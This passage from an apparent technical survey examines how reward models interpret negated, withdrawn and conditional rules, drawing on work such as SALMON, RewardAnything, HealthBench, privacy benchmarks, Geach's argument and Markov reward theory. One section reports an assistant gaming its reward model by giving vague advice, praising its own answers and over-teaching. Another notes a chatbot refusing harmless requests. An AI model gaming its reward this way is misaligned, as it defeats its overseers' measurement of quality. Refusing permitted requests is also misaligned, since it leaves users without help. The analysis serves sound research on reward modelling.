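Sun and colleagues first sampled two responses to each prompt and asked the language model that had written them which one better satisfied each of ten principles, such as Concise, Ethical and Specific. The preference score for each principle was the difference between the log probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of presentation.

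They then wrote a negative version of every principle. For each training example, they drew a random subset of the principles and negated some of them at random. The principle with the largest score gap between the two responses determined which response the reward model should score higher. An example in the paper's appendix has the following scores, with Ethical as the negated principle.

| Principle | Response A | Response B | A's lead | A's lead with Ethical negated |
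|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

Without the negation, Ethical has the largest gap and B gets the label. Adding the negation reverses the sign of the gap, so A gets the label instead. Under the negated rule, the AI must avoid content that is free from offensive or harmful material, so the reward model learns to prefer the less ethical response when the rule requires it.

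Negating Ethical is reversal, the operation that turned a prohibition into an obligation when applied to a whole score. Withdrawing Ethical would instead remove it from the comparison. In the paper's example, that would also favour A, because A leads on the other two principles. But if B had led by 1 on both Concise and Specific, A would still get the label by a margin of 2 if Ethical were negated, whereas B would get it if Ethical were withdrawn.

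The negative version of Concise is also an opposite, though an odd one, under which the response should "circumvent directly addressing the task". A rambling reply that answers the question satisfies neither version. But if the labels reverse the Concise score, as in the worked example for Ethical, the less concise reply is labeled better even when it answers in full. The label may then fit "be long-winded" better than it fits the rule given to the model.

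Because the subsets are random, the reward model is also trained on many examples that omit a given principle, which resembles deleting it. No example includes a statement that a principle no longer matters. A model trained this way is taught how to handle a rule, its reverse and its absence, but would have to infer the meaning of "need not" from its general knowledge of English.

### Prohibitions against reward hacking

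Sun and colleagues report that the negative principles made the reward model understand prohibitions. They relied on this when they trained the assistant, which had found three ways to raise its score without giving better answers:

- It offered high-level advice in place of a concrete solution.
- It praised its own response.
- It taught too much, for example by adding a similar worked example after solving a mathematics problem.

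The usual remedy is to collect new human comparisons that penalise the behaviour. Sun and colleagues instead wrote one principle against each pattern and added them to the rules the reward model was reading, without changing the model. They describe the additions as markedly effective.

The researchers tested the prohibition on self-praise directly in an appendix. They took pairs of responses from a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and added a sentence, presumably to the worse response in each pair, calling that response helpful, accurate and safe. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model chose the response that people preferred.

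| Principles the reward model read | Original pairs | Pairs with added self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Harmlessness | 59.2% | 15.0% |
| Rules against reward hacking, such as avoiding comments on one's own response | 69.8% | 89.8% |
| None (an ordinary reward model) | 71.8% | 56.3% |

Adding a sentence of self-praise to the worse response made the reward model prefer that response most of the time when it was given the helpfulness principles. When it was given the prohibitions instead, its accuracy was higher than on the original pairs, probably because the self-praise now helped identify the worse response. A model that ignored the word "avoid" would not be expected to penalise self-praise, so this is good evidence that the reward model applied one prohibition correctly.

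It is weaker evidence for the claim about training. None of the experiments, in the main text or the appendices, isolates negation. Sun and colleagues did not train a second reward model without the negative principles, so the language model's earlier training might have been enough without them. They also did not score the same responses under a rule and its negation, or test a withdrawal.

Sun and colleagues did use deletion in one experiment. LLaMA-2-Chat, a chatbot based on the same language model, sometimes refused harmless requests. To reduce these refusals, they removed the safety principles and trained the chatbot further with only helpfulness principles. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation on a 10-point scale, rose from 6.88 to 6.95. They did not report how often it refused harmless requests before and after, so the result is weak evidence about whether deleting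 a rule restores a permission.

Editing the rule also cannot change rewards calculated outside the reward model. Sun and colleagues added one such reward, a bonus for length. For general questions, it was 5 times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) divided by 1,024, so a response of 512 tokens would get 2.5 and one of 128 tokens about 0.6. Even if the reward model interpreted "You need not be concise" correctly, the longer response would still get about 1.9 more from the bonus.

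### RewardAnything and RABench

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically whether reward models can follow rules they have not seen. They wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of responses, and kept 50 for a benchmark called RABench.

For each principle and prompt, ten language models wrote responses that tried to follow the principle. Four other language models scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm extracted the part of the ranking that enough of them agreed on. Two people checked every ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept the 1,002 that both accepted, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

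Their reward model, RewardAnything, has 8 billion parameters and started as Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. It reads the principle, the prompt and a list of responses, writes out its reasoning, and gives every response a score and a rank. Yu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on the other 150 principles. The training reward penalised it more for putting two responses in the wrong order when their quality was very different than when it was nearly equal.

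| Model | Pairs ranked correctly on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 71.3% |
| Three ordinary reward models | 63.0% to 71.4% |
| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

The baseline in the last row, a model that never saw the principles, still ranked two thirds of the pairs correctly, presumably because the response that follows a principle is often better in other ways too. Only the gain from 67.4% to 81.9% comes from having the rule. Accuracy fell to 73.9% when RewardAnything had to score without reasoning.

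RABench doesn't show how well any of these models handles negation. Most of the principles that Yu and colleagues give as examples require a quality, such as a clear structure or an encouraging tone, although one requires language without jargon. The researchers report results by subject and by type of principle, with no separate figure for negated or withdrawn rules, so a model could misread every such rule without its score revealing the problem.

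Another experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to testing a withdrawal. They used the hard part of the existing RM-Bench benchmark, where a correct but brief response competes with a wrong but detailed one. RewardAnything's accuracy was 82.5% when its principle was to consider only correctness and ignore length completely. Accuracy was 81.6% when the principle let length decide between equally correct responses, and notably lower when it gave length and correctness equal importance.

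So an explicit instruction can stop length from overriding correctness. But the same instruction also specified what the model should attend to, and the responses always differed in correctness. When "Be concise" is withdrawn, the difficult case is two equally correct replies, where any preference for the longer one would show that the model had kept its habit of favoring length.

Researchers could adapt RABench to cover all four edits by keeping the responses fixed and changing only the rule. A model that ignored the rule would rank each pair the same way under "Be concise" and "Be long-winded", so it would get exactly half of these pairs right. This would remove the advantage that raised the model without principles to 67.4%. For withdrawal, researchers would first need to measure how strongly a model favours length when the rule doesn't mention it. They could then check whether "You need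 not be concise" brings that preference close to zero.

Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train an assistant, with a written principle in place of human comparisons. Under this principle, the assistant should refuse harmful requests gently and avoid refusing safe ones. The assistant refused slightly fewer safe requests than before, and its refusal rate for unsafe ones stayed high. The principle included an explicit statement of what not to refuse, unlike the change to SALMON, which removed safety principles. The experiment did not compare the two approaches, so it cannot show how much the explicit statement contributed.

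### Criteria with negative points

Some developers replace a general principle with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that are each worth points. A language model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the points add up to a score. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test answers to health questions, and some of the criteria are worth negative points.

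A negative criterion describes a fault, so the grader has to answer "met" when the response is bad. Suppose the clinic's rubric contains the criterion "Sends the record without the patient's consent", worth −8 points. A grader that took "met" to mean "good" would reverse the result:

| Reply | Correct answer | Points | Answer if "met" means "good" | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the record without consent | Met | −8 | Not met | 0 |
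| Declines | Not met | 0 | Met | −8 |

The developer could rewrite the criterion as "Does not send the record without the patient's consent", worth +8. The correct scores would then be 0 for sending and 8 for declining. The gap between the replies is still 8, so the two versions are equivalent for choosing between them. This only moves the negation from the points into the sentence, where the grader has to interpret it.

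The original wording may be safer. If text graders share the trouble that Elfatairy and colleagues' image models had with "non-wooden", they should do better when the criterion describes the fault directly and carries negative points. Another option is an affirmative criterion with positive points, such as "Keeps the record confidential". But a vague or evasive reply might also meet this criterion, and it could penalise a disclosure the patient had agreed to.

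Overall accuracy can hide a grader's mistakes on negative criteria. If one criterion in ten is negative and the grader gets all of those backwards, it can still be right on 90% of the criteria. Accuracy on the negative criteria alone would reveal the problem, but it can also mislead when faults are rare. If 5% of the replies disclose a record without consent, a grader that always answers "not met" is right 95% of the time and misses every disclosure. Developers therefore need to know both how often the grader catches real faults and how often it reports faults that aren't there.

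A rubric can remove a preference more cleanly than a written principle can. If length carries no points, a grader that checks only the listed criteria gives a short and a long reply the same total when both meet the same ones. A preference for long replies can still return through a criterion such as "Explains the topic thoroughly", which a grader may be quicker to mark as met when the reply is long.

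### Prohibitions in instructions to other systems

Studies of instruction-following models suggest how a prohibition can fail. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), Rana asked a language model with 7 billion parameters to complete phrases with one word while forbidding the obvious answer. For example, the model had to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". Rana first measured how likely the forbidden word was without the prohibition, then sampled 40,000 answers to 2,500 prompts that included it.

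The forbidden word appeared in 5% of the answers when its probability before the prohibition was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. For words in the higher group, the prohibition lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 when it worked and only 0.19 when it failed. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, since a word that appears must have kept a high probability. In 27% of the failures, the prohibition made the forbidden word more likely.

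These results come from one small model that was choosing words, not scoring responses. But rule-conditioned reward models start as similar language models, so a prohibition may affect their scores least when it forbids what they already favour most. For example, a rule against long answers might work on a reward model that slightly favours them but fail on one that strongly does. Tests of a rule should therefore include the behaviour the model would otherwise reward most.

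Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, found more severe failures in robots that used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In five household tasks, they gave a robot arm instructions with an exclusion, such as a request for a piece of tableware but not the knife. They also gave it affirmative instructions for the same tasks, including direct requests for the knife.

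Before any training on negation, the arm succeeded in 229 of 250 affirmative trials but only 31 of 250 negated ones. The table gives the negated trials for each task.

| Exclusion | Successes before, out of 50 | Successes after, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve meat and vegetables without mixing them | 9 | 40 |
| Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 4 | 47 |
| Clear everything from the table except the diamond | 1 | 50 |
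| Put a bowl in the microwave, but not the steel one | 0 | 48 |
| Hand over some tableware, but not the knife | 17 | 37 |

The arm could put either bowl in the microwave when the instruction named it. If it had ignored the exclusion and picked a bowl at random, it would have chosen correctly about half the time. It never succeeded in 50 attempts, which suggests that mentioning the steel bowl made the arm more likely to choose it.

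The training method, NegaAlign, pairs each negated instruction with an affirmative one that satisfies it and another that breaks it. If the negated instruction excludes the knife, "Hand me the spoon" satisfies it and "Hand me the knife" breaks it. Small added layers learn to make the model's internal representation of the negated instruction resemble that of the satisfying one, and a gate learns to apply this change only when the instruction contains a negation. The method also aligns the model's representation of the parts of the image where the two affirmative instructions have different effects. The original model stays frozen, and training requires no demonstrations of a robot obeying a negated instruction.

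After this training, the arm succeeded in 222 of 250 negated trials and 227 of 250 affirmative ones. It still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 trials when told to, so it had not just learned to avoid knives. In simulation, removing the gate and applying the change to every instruction reduced success on affirmative instructions from 92.5% to 40.5%. The model therefore had to detect negation as well as learn how to respond to it.

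Li and colleagues also tried using a second language model to rewrite each negated instruction as an affirmative one before the robot received it. In simulation, this worked in 55.7% of negated trials, compared with 88.5% for NegaAlign. Some rewrites dropped the exclusion, turning an instruction to serve any food except the chips into an instruction to serve any food. A developer who uses a language model to tidy up the rules for a reward model could lose a prohibition in the same way.

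The evidence for the improvement is limited because Li and colleagues tested the robot on the same five negated instructions they used in training. The robot may have learned that "not the knife" means "the spoon", which would fail in a kitchen where the only other item was a fork. The instructions also never withdrew a requirement. Someone who says "You need not bring the knife" leaves the robot free to bring it, but training that treats every negation as an exclusion could teach the robot to leave it behind. Similarly, a reward model trained only on rules and their opposites could treat "You need not be concise" as a ban on concision and penalise every short reply.

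## Prohibitions that hold only under a condition

The rule "Do not send a record without the patient's consent" forbids sending the record only if the patient has not agreed. That condition is factual, and someone can check it in the patient's file. In "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong", the condition is itself a moral judgment. Someone can assert this sentence without condemning either act, but anyone who accepts that lying is wrong should also accept that getting your brother to lie is wrong.

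A reward model can detect a fact such as consent in the prompt, but it must also combine that fact with the response correctly. Links between verdicts are harder to represent because the model outputs only scores for responses.

### Why adding separate scores fails

Some developers build a score by adding separate terms, as in the compositional preference models of Go and colleagues. Let s be 1 if the response sends the record and 0 if it declines, and let n be 1 if the patient has not consented and 0 if she has. With one term for each,

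score = a·s + b·n

Both replies answer the same request, so n is the same for both and b·n cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The score for sending minus the score for declining is therefore a, whether or not the patient has consented. No value of a works in both cases, because a must be negative without consent, when sending is wrong and should score lower, and zero or positive with consent, when sending is not wrong and should not score lower.

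More elaborate terms don't help as long as they stay separate. If the score is f(response) + g(facts), then g cancels in the same way, however complicated the two functions are. The repair is a term that depends on the response and the fact together, which statisticians call an interaction:

score = a·s + b·n + d·s·n

The score for sending now minus the score for the other reply is a if the patient has consented and a + d if she hasn't. If a is 0 and d is −3, the two replies score the same with consent, and sending now scores 3 lower without it.

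The same mistake can occur in a rubric. A developer might give −5 points for "Sends the record" and +5 for "The patient has consented", hoping that consent will excuse sending the record.

| | Sending | Declining |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has consented | 0 | 5 |
| The patient has not consented | −5 | 0 |

Sending scores 5 points lower than declining in both rows, because declining also earns the points for consent. The single criterion "Sends the record without the patient's consent" avoids this problem because it expresses the product s·n.

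A reward model with a scalar output can represent a conditional prohibition, because neural networks can learn interactions, but the training data may not show that the prohibition is conditional. Let a be the effect of sending on the reward when the patient has consented, and d the change in that effect when the patient has not. If no patient in the data has consented, the comparisons determine a + d but not a. A total ban on sending (a = −3, d = 0) then fits the data as well as the conditional rule (a = 0, d = −3).

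### Consent in theories of privacy

Privacy researchers describe such conditions using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark based on the theory, describes a disclosure by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and "transmission principle", such as consent or confidentiality. In the formal version in *Context Reasoner* (2025), a disclosure complies with the norms of its context if at least one transmission principle holds for it. Disclosures are therefore prohibited by default. Because one principle is enough, consent could excuse a disclosure that broke another rule, unless the principle about consent mentions that rule.

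In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) looked for these factors inside four open language models and found that the models represent the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle separately. A classifier could identify each factor almost perfectly from the part of the internal state that represents it, but did no better than chance from the parts that represent the other two. Even so, Llama 3.1 disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios, half of which called for discretion.

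A model that represents recipient and consent separately still has to combine them. Wang and colleagues also altered the models' internal states directly. Changing one factor at a time increased leaks, while changing all three together reduced them by 89%. Three increases could not add up to a decrease, so the factors seem to work in combination. The experiment tested models that write replies, and a reward model built from one of them might behave differently.

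### Preferences that reverse with the context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested whether reward models respond to conditions of this kind. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples, each with a prompt, a context and two responses. Each example is paired with another that has the same prompt and responses but a context that reverses the preference. In one pair, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context describes a student in a nutrition class, who needs the response with nutritional facts, and the other describes a student in a business competition, who needs the response about the food industry.

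A model that added separate scores for context and response would rank the two essays the same way for both students, so it would get half of these examples right. The table gives accuracy separately for contexts that state what the response should contain (criteria) and contexts that describe the user's situation (scenarios).

| Model | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13 billion parameters) | 87.6% | 77.3% |
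| Mistral RM (7 billion) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral RM after training on such examples | 98.5% | 96.2% |

All five models scored well above half, so they had learned interactions between context and response. They all did worse with scenarios than with criteria, because they had to infer why the facts in a scenario mattered. Consent is closer to a scenario, because the form doesn't include instructions for judging a reply. The results in the last row are encouraging, but the test examples came from the same generator as the training examples, and Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their method made the examples rather easy.

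Consent also differs from these contexts because it lifts a prohibition without reversing a preference. A model trained on data from these contexts learns that one response's lead over the other changes sign, but never that it should fall to zero. A reward model trained on similar data about patient records might learn that sending them is better than declining whenever the patient has agreed.

In one context, where quality should stop mattering, Pitis and colleagues asked for nonsense and told the model to rate responses at random, so agreement with people's original preferences should have been 50%. In another, they asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher, so agreement should have been as low as possible. The table shows the results on votes from Chatbot Arena.

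| Model | No added context | Rate at random | Prefer bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Mistral RM | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Mistral RM after training on context | 77.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |

UltraRM's preferences barely changed under either instruction. The retrained Mistral model came close to 50% under the first instruction but stayed there under the second, which should have reversed most of its preferences. Even a result of exactly 50% would not show that a model scores the responses equally, because strong preferences in random directions would also produce 50%. A test of permission should therefore measure the gap between the scores a model gives the responses.

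Later work measured such a gap for a stated condition. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) changed one criterion in a rubric and measured how a reward model's preferences changed across 398 pairs of responses. The log-odds shifted by 4.58 on average towards the response that the new criterion favoured, which typically multiplies the odds nearly a hundredfold. But the edit again favoured one of the responses, so the experiment shows that the model is sensitive to a condition, not that it can stop at a tie. *MiCRo* (2025) instead combines a mixture of preference models with routing that depends on the context. If the context sets each model's weight, that weight multiplies the model's output, so the design has a built-in interaction between the context and the models' outputs.

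Sometimes the prompt doesn't state whether the condition holds. Pitis and colleagues prove that a reward model's error is at most the sum of two parts, one from misjudging the responses when the facts are known and one from misjudging the facts. Suppose the reward for sending should be 1 higher than the reward for holding back if the patient consented and 4 lower if she didn't, and consent is 70% likely. On average, sending scores 0.5 lower, so the assistant should hold back. A model that has both differences right but thinks consent is 90% likely would score sending 0.5 higher. Finding the consent form would correct this error, but training on more comparisons that show the form would not.

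### Geach's argument

Peter Geach used conditionals about moral verdicts to attack theories on which calling an act bad means condemning it. According to Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, he first made the point in 1960 and developed it in a 1965 article, *Assertion*. His example there, which Meacham (2023) quotes, concerned tormenting a cat. With lying instead, the inference runs:

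1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Someone who asserts the first line condemns lying, but someone who asserts only the second does not. If "wrong" meant what it does because speakers use it to condemn, it would have a different meaning in the second line, and the argument would depend on an ambiguity. But the argument is plainly valid, so "wrong" must mean the same in both lines.

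Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, traces most later answers to the problem back to a 1970 reply by R. M. Hare. Hare pointed out that "green" means the same in "this is green" and "this is not green", and that "not" accounts for the difference in when the two sentences are true. Expressivists could similarly explain the attitude a conditional expresses in terms of the attitudes its parts would express on their own. Schroeder adds that such an explanation must also predict which inferences are valid.

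An inference is valid only if its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion. Here, nobody should be able to coherently accept the two premises along with "getting your little brother to lie is not wrong". That denial is an outer negation, so an expressivist must be able to explain "not wrong" in order to explain the inference.

The inconsistency also has to be a contradiction. Simon Blackburn proposed that the conditional expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying but not of getting your brother to lie. Anyone who accepted the premises but not the conclusion would then be in a state she disapproves of. Mark van Roojen objected that this counts some invalid arguments as valid. Suppose the second line instead read "It is wrong to disapprove of lying without disapproving of getting your little brother to lie." On Blackburn's account, this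 sentence expresses the same attitude as the conditional, yet the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who thinks lying is wrong and lies anyway fails to live up to her own standards, but she hasn't contradicted herself.

Schroeder's own analysis avoids this objection. On his view, to think an act wrong is to be for blaming people for it. The conditional expresses being for a policy of either not blaming people for lying or blaming them for getting their brothers to lie. Someone who accepts the premises but denies the conclusion is for that policy, for blaming people for lying, and for not blaming them for getting their brothers to lie. She cannot do all three, so her attitudes conflict in the same way as inconsistent intentions.

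### Testing links between verdicts

A reward model might give low scores both to lying and to getting a brother to lie. These scores are consistent with Geach's conditional, but a model that had learned two unrelated prohibitions would also produce them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change one score and see whether the other changes too.

Researchers could start with an act on which the model has no firm view, such as faxing a record, and add statements to the prompt. This would be a better test than persuading the model that lying is not wrong, because that claim and the conditional together imply nothing about getting a child to lie, which might be wrong for another reason, such as its effect on the child. Researchers could then measure how much higher "It is wrong" scores than "It is not wrong", both for faxing the record and for asking a colleague to fax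 it. The table shows how those differences should change.

| Statements added to the prompt | Faxing | Asking a colleague to fax |
|---|---|---|
| "If faxing a record is wrong, asking a colleague to fax it is wrong." | No change | No change |
| "Faxing a record is wrong." | Rises | May rise |
| Both of the above | Rises | Rises |
| The conditional and "Asking a colleague to fax a record is not wrong." | Falls | Falls |

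The first row tests Geach's point. A reward model that penalized faxing more after reading only the conditional would be treating a mention of wrongness as a condemnation. In the second row, the model may already assume the link between the condition and the prohibition without reading it, so the third row is informative only in comparison with the second. The last row tests the reverse inference, from denying that faxing is wrong to denying the condition.

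Stating the principle tests how the model interprets a prompt, while retraining would test whether the model has learned the link. A developer could train the model on comparisons that reject faxing, then check how it scores requests for a colleague to fax the record when the prompt contains no rule. Those requests would share the word "fax" with the training data, so a drop in their scores might reflect vocabulary alone. Asking a colleague not to fax the record would be a useful control, because it uses the same words but its score should not drop.

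*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similarly structured experiment on personalised reward models, which predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. The researchers reversed some of the earlier choices and counted how often the prediction changed. They kept only reversals after which every user consistent with the new choices would prefer the other response, so a model that followed the implications of those choices would always change its prediction. In this experiment, users' tastes link the earlier choices to the next one, but researchers could use moral principles instead.

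Researchers who edit facts stored in language models face the same question. If an edit changes who a country's president is, the model should also change its answer about who the president's spouse is. An edit to a moral verdict would need similar checks, including checks that verdicts that should stay the same have not changed.

### Rules for after a breach

The rule "Do not share the record, but if you do, share the minimum" includes an instruction for what an assistant should do if it breaks the first part. Standard deontic logic has trouble with such instructions. A natural translation is O(p → m), meaning it is obligatory that if the assistant shares the record (p), it shares the minimum (m). But if sharing is forbidden, the assistant shares nothing in any permissible possibility, so the formula is true whatever m stands for, even "the assistant shares the whole file."

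Bengt Hansson in 1969, and David Lewis in the 1970s, solved this problem with a ranking. To find out what someone ought to do given a condition, set aside every possibility in which the condition fails and look at the best of those that remain. A scalar reward model supplies the ranking directly:

| Response when the patient has refused consent | Score |
|---|---|
| Declines | 2.0 |
| Tells the employer only when the patient can return to work | −1.0 |
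| Sends the whole file | −4.0 |

Suppose a reward model ranks declining to share information above sharing the minimum, and sharing the minimum above sharing more. Declining is best, so sharing is forbidden. Among the responses that share something, sharing the minimum is best, so an assistant that shares should share the minimum. Both conclusions follow from the ranking alone and don't need a zero point on the reward scale. Best-of-n sampling would also obey the rule, because it would pick the minimal disclosure if no candidate declined.

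Reinforcement learning preserves the order too. If the original language model gives the three responses equal probability and β is 1, the trained assistant declines 95% of the time, shares the minimum 4.7% of the time and sends the file 0.2% of the time. When it breaches the rule, it shares the minimum about 95% of the time, a preference that labeling both disclosures "wrong" would have removed.

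A reward model needs comparisons between two wrong responses to learn the order, but developers may be tempted to discard these comparisons as useless. The model also needs separate comparisons for breaches that have already happened. Once the employer has the file, the breach is part of the prompt, and the assistant has to choose between telling the patient, asking the employer to delete the file and doing nothing. The scores in the table don't rank those options.

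### Courses of action

Many assistants take a series of actions before anyone judges the result. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is usually Markov, meaning it depends on the current state and action but not on what came before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether such rewards can always separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, where a policy is a rule that selects an action in each state.

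They prove that the answer is no with an example that has two states and two actions. In a clinical version, a patient asks the clinic to send her record to exactly one of two specialists. The specialists' requests arrive one after the other, and the state shows only which request is open. Let u₁ and u₂ be the rewards for sending the record at the first and second requests, with no reward for withholding it.

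| The record goes to | Total reward | "Exactly one" | "At most one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither specialist | 0 | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| The first only | u₁ | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The second only | u₂ | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Both | u₁ + u₂ | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

If the rule is to disclose to exactly one specialist, disclosing to the second alone must earn more than disclosing to neither, so u₂, the reward for the second disclosure, must be positive. But disclosing to the first alone must earn more than disclosing to both, so u₂ must also be negative. Discounting later rewards doesn't resolve the contradiction, because it rescales u₂ without changing its sign. Adding separate rewards fails here for the same reason it failed for consent, which is that whether the second disclosure is wrong depends on the first.

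"At most one" is less demanding. Setting both rewards to −1 gives totals of 0, −1, −1 and −2, so every acceptable course beats the unacceptable one. But this works only if both rewards are negative, and an assistant that maximises total reward will then never send the record to anyone, although the patient permitted it. The three acceptable courses are equally good only if both rewards are zero, and then sending the record to both specialists is equally good too.

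*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule. A reward can make exactly the acceptable policies optimal if and only if each state has a list of acceptable actions and every way of choosing from those lists is acceptable. Neither of the patient's instructions fits this pattern. Such cases also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets were impossible to express.

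Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) reply in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by asking which preferences a Markov reward can capture. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Under their interpretation, it holds exactly when preferences over histories satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, the first of which rules out incomparability. The fifth is that adding the same first step to two possible futures may weaken or remove the preference between them, but not reverse it.

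The patient's request breaks the fifth axiom, because sending the record to the second specialist is better than withholding it if the assistant has withheld it from the first, and worse if the assistant has sent it to the first. This explains the counterexample but doesn't show that the request is unreasonable. Bowling and colleagues also point to later work by Abel and colleagues, which removes the difficulty by adding information to the state. If the state includes whether the first specialist has the record, the second reward can depend on it, just as the interaction term made the score for sharing depend on consent.

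A reward model that reads the whole transcript already has this information. Developers can reward each step by how much it changes the transcript's score. Suppose the score is 1 when exactly one specialist has the record and 0 otherwise. Sending the record to the second specialist then earns 1 if the first was refused it and −1 if the first already has it. Bowling and colleagues describe rewards of this form, but caution that they may require remembering everything that has happened.

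Another counterexample from Abel and colleagues involves policies that differ only in a state they never reach. Suppose two assistants never disclose a record without consent, but if they did, one would ask the employer to delete it and the other would do nothing. Every reward function gives them the same total reward, so none can rank the first higher. Bowling and colleagues answer that policies with identical outcomes should count as equally good. This seems right if the assistants are certain never to disclose a record without consent, but a clinic writes a rule about what to do after a breach because it expects occasional mistakes. With even a small chance of a breach, the outcomes differ and a reward function can favour the first assistant.

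Limits on average cost, like the one in Safe RLHF, raise a further problem because whether a reply is acceptable depends on the assistant's other replies. Suppose the average cost must not exceed zero. Style A has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of 0, and style B has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of 1, so only A meets the limit. Now suppose half of the replies are in a very cautious style with a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −2. The other half can be in either style without exceeding the limit, so the preference switches from A to B, which is more helpful. Bowling and colleagues show that this kind of reversal violates the expected-utility axiom of independence, so a single reward can't in general replace the limit.

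Developers could instead state the patient's request in linear temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time, such as "the record never goes to both specialists". But according to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), when neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, a formula can only divide policies into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. It couldn't rank declining above a minimal disclosure and a minimal disclosure above sending the whole file.

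## Combining separate judgements

Developers often score a response on several questions, such as whether it is accurate and whether it discloses a record, and then combine the scores into one number. Logic also builds complex judgements from simple ones, using "and", "or", "if" and "not". If a method of combining scores followed the rules of logic, a developer could train a model to recognise "sending is wrong" and then use its score to calculate one for "sending is not wrong".

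### Weighted sums

Go and colleagues combined judgements by adding them. They asked a language model to grade each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality and readability, and used the response's length as a fourteenth. They rescaled each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then fitted a logistic regression to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ₁(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + … + λ₁₄(f₁₄(A) − f₁₄(B)))

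Here f₁(A) is the value of the first feature for response A, and λ₁ is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score that developers can separate into the contribution of each feature. Go and colleagues call the result a compositional preference model.

In one test, each model picked the best of 16 responses from a small language model. Claude 2, a language model from 2023, then compared that response with one drawn at random from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the picked response on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences between assistants' responses.

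| Model that picked the response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Compositional model with grades from GPT-3.5 | 0.810 |
| Compositional model with grades from Flan-T5-XL | 0.742 |
| Flan-T5-XL's grade for helpfulness alone | 0.707 |
| Standard reward model built on Flan-T5-XL | 0.588 |

The helpfulness grade alone accounts for most of the gain over the standard model. Combining features added only 0.035, about as much as the standard error, so the main advantage may come from asking a language model for a grade. The GPT-3.5 figure comes from a single trial.

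The compositional models were also more robust than the standard one. In the experiment where Go and colleagues trained models on another reward model's labels, they compared each trained model's average scores with the labelling model's across different numbers of candidates. The rank correlation was 0.997 and 0.926 for the two compositional models and 0.665 for the standard one. A model with only 14 weights is less able to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

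Suppose a developer adds the feature "sends the record". A negative weight lowers the score of every reply that sends the record, and a positive weight raises it. A weight of zero comes closest to "sending is not wrong", but it applies whether or not the patient has consented, because separate terms can't make a prohibition conditional. Go and colleagues penalised large weights, which pulls a weight towards zero when the data give little support for it. A zero could therefore mean either that annotators accepted sending the record or that hardly any examples involved sending it.

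The sign of a weight is easy to misread. For the feature "biased", a grade of 10 meant "not biased at all", so the positive weight of 0.178 on Flan-T5's grades rewards the absence of bias. Readability had a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5's grades and −0.120 with Flan-T5's. It overlaps with another feature, "easy to understand", which had a positive weight, and a regression can give one of two overlapping features a negative weight to offset the other. The negative weight therefore probably doesn't mean that people disliked readable answers.

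A sum also lets a high score on one feature make up for a low score on another, just as a high enough score elsewhere can outweigh a fixed penalty. An "and" should fail when either part fails, but a sum can still be high.

### Rules and rubrics

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) applies a weighted sum to safety training. A language model answers yes or no to propositions about a response, such as whether it criticises the user's request in judgmental language. Developers decide in advance whether a prompt calls for a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. Each of these three response types has its own 18 to 23 features and its own rules, which rank responses as ideal, less good or unacceptable.

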